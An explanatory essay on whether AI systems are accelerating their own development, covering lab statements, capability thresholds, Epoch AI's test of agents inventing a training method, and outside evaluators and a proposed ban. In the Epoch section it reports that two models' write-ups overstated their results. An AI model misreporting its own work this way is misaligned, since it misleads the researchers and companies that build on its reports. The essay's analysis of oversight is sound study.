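
Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that progress in its models' capabilities had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing and organizational investment.

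In late November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps build its successors. Both statements could be true if each advance is harder to find than the last, because a company may then need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. But the October statement is better evidence about speed, because it comes from a measured trend and the November one comes from an interview.

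OpenAI uses an index of the skills a model would need to improve AI systems. A higher score means a model has become better at such work. It doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, because that also depends on computing power, review and which experiments people choose to run. The index also doesn't show whether a model that is better at assigned research tasks would choose good tasks itself.

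The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework set the "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below "High", including Sol, the model that post-trained Luna. The Decoder also reports that tokens per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. That figure measures how much researchers use the model, and longer outputs would raise it even if the research went no faster.

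### Inventing a training method

A more direct test is whether a model can find a new way to train models. The research group Epoch AI ran such a test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI then asked AI agents to invent a method that would improve training as much, and let them spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

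GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already had information about that method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

The test covers only one method, and that method is hard to match because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Most people with the same budget might not have matched it either. Still, a gain of 15% is far below the 97% that Anthropic's agents achieved on weak supervision, so success on one research problem does not reliably predict success on the next. The write-ups also overstated the results, so someone has to check them before a company builds on them.

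Epoch AI's results are compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small steps, such as making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents could speed up those steps considerably without inventing a major method. METR likewise found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

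### Whether a company counts as a "self"

A sceptic can object that the company, rather than any AI system, improves itself in these examples, since its staff set the goals, design the tests and pay for the computing. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but few people would call a chip design program self-improving. AIDE² ran for eight days without anyone intervening, whereas people at an AI company make decisions every day.

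The counterargument is that a loop can include people and still be recursive. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes each generation of AI systems as contributing to the next. If a better model speeds up the development of the next one, the effect on the rest of the world is similar whether or not a person approved each step. Anthropic adds that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because each person would direct more and more work.

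That reply is right about the loop, but it is weaker support for compounding. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work and can't go any faster, progress can never exceed 20 times its old rate, by the same reasoning as in the table above. That limit would still allow enormous change. But a single doubling isn't compounding, and METR's public figure doesn't show whether the rate is still rising, because it compares the average rates of two periods. For the rate to keep rising, AI's help has to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find.

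The sceptic's point does matter for responsibility, because as long as a company's staff make the decisions, they can slow down or stop, and outsiders can hold them to account.

### Outside assessors and a proposed ban

Outsiders need access to do that. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for evaluators who work inside AI companies, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

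OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are voluntary, and METR's report on Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove even when the evaluators have seen the evidence.

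In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

Such a ban would have to specify what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica (2026) raises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A ban on any model that helps to build its successor would cover ordinary coding assistants. If the law covered only full automation, a company might avoid it by having one person approve each step. Legislators could instead limit the speed of progress, but the companies hold the data needed to measure it, so enforcement would need assessors whose access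 and findings the companies could not restrict.
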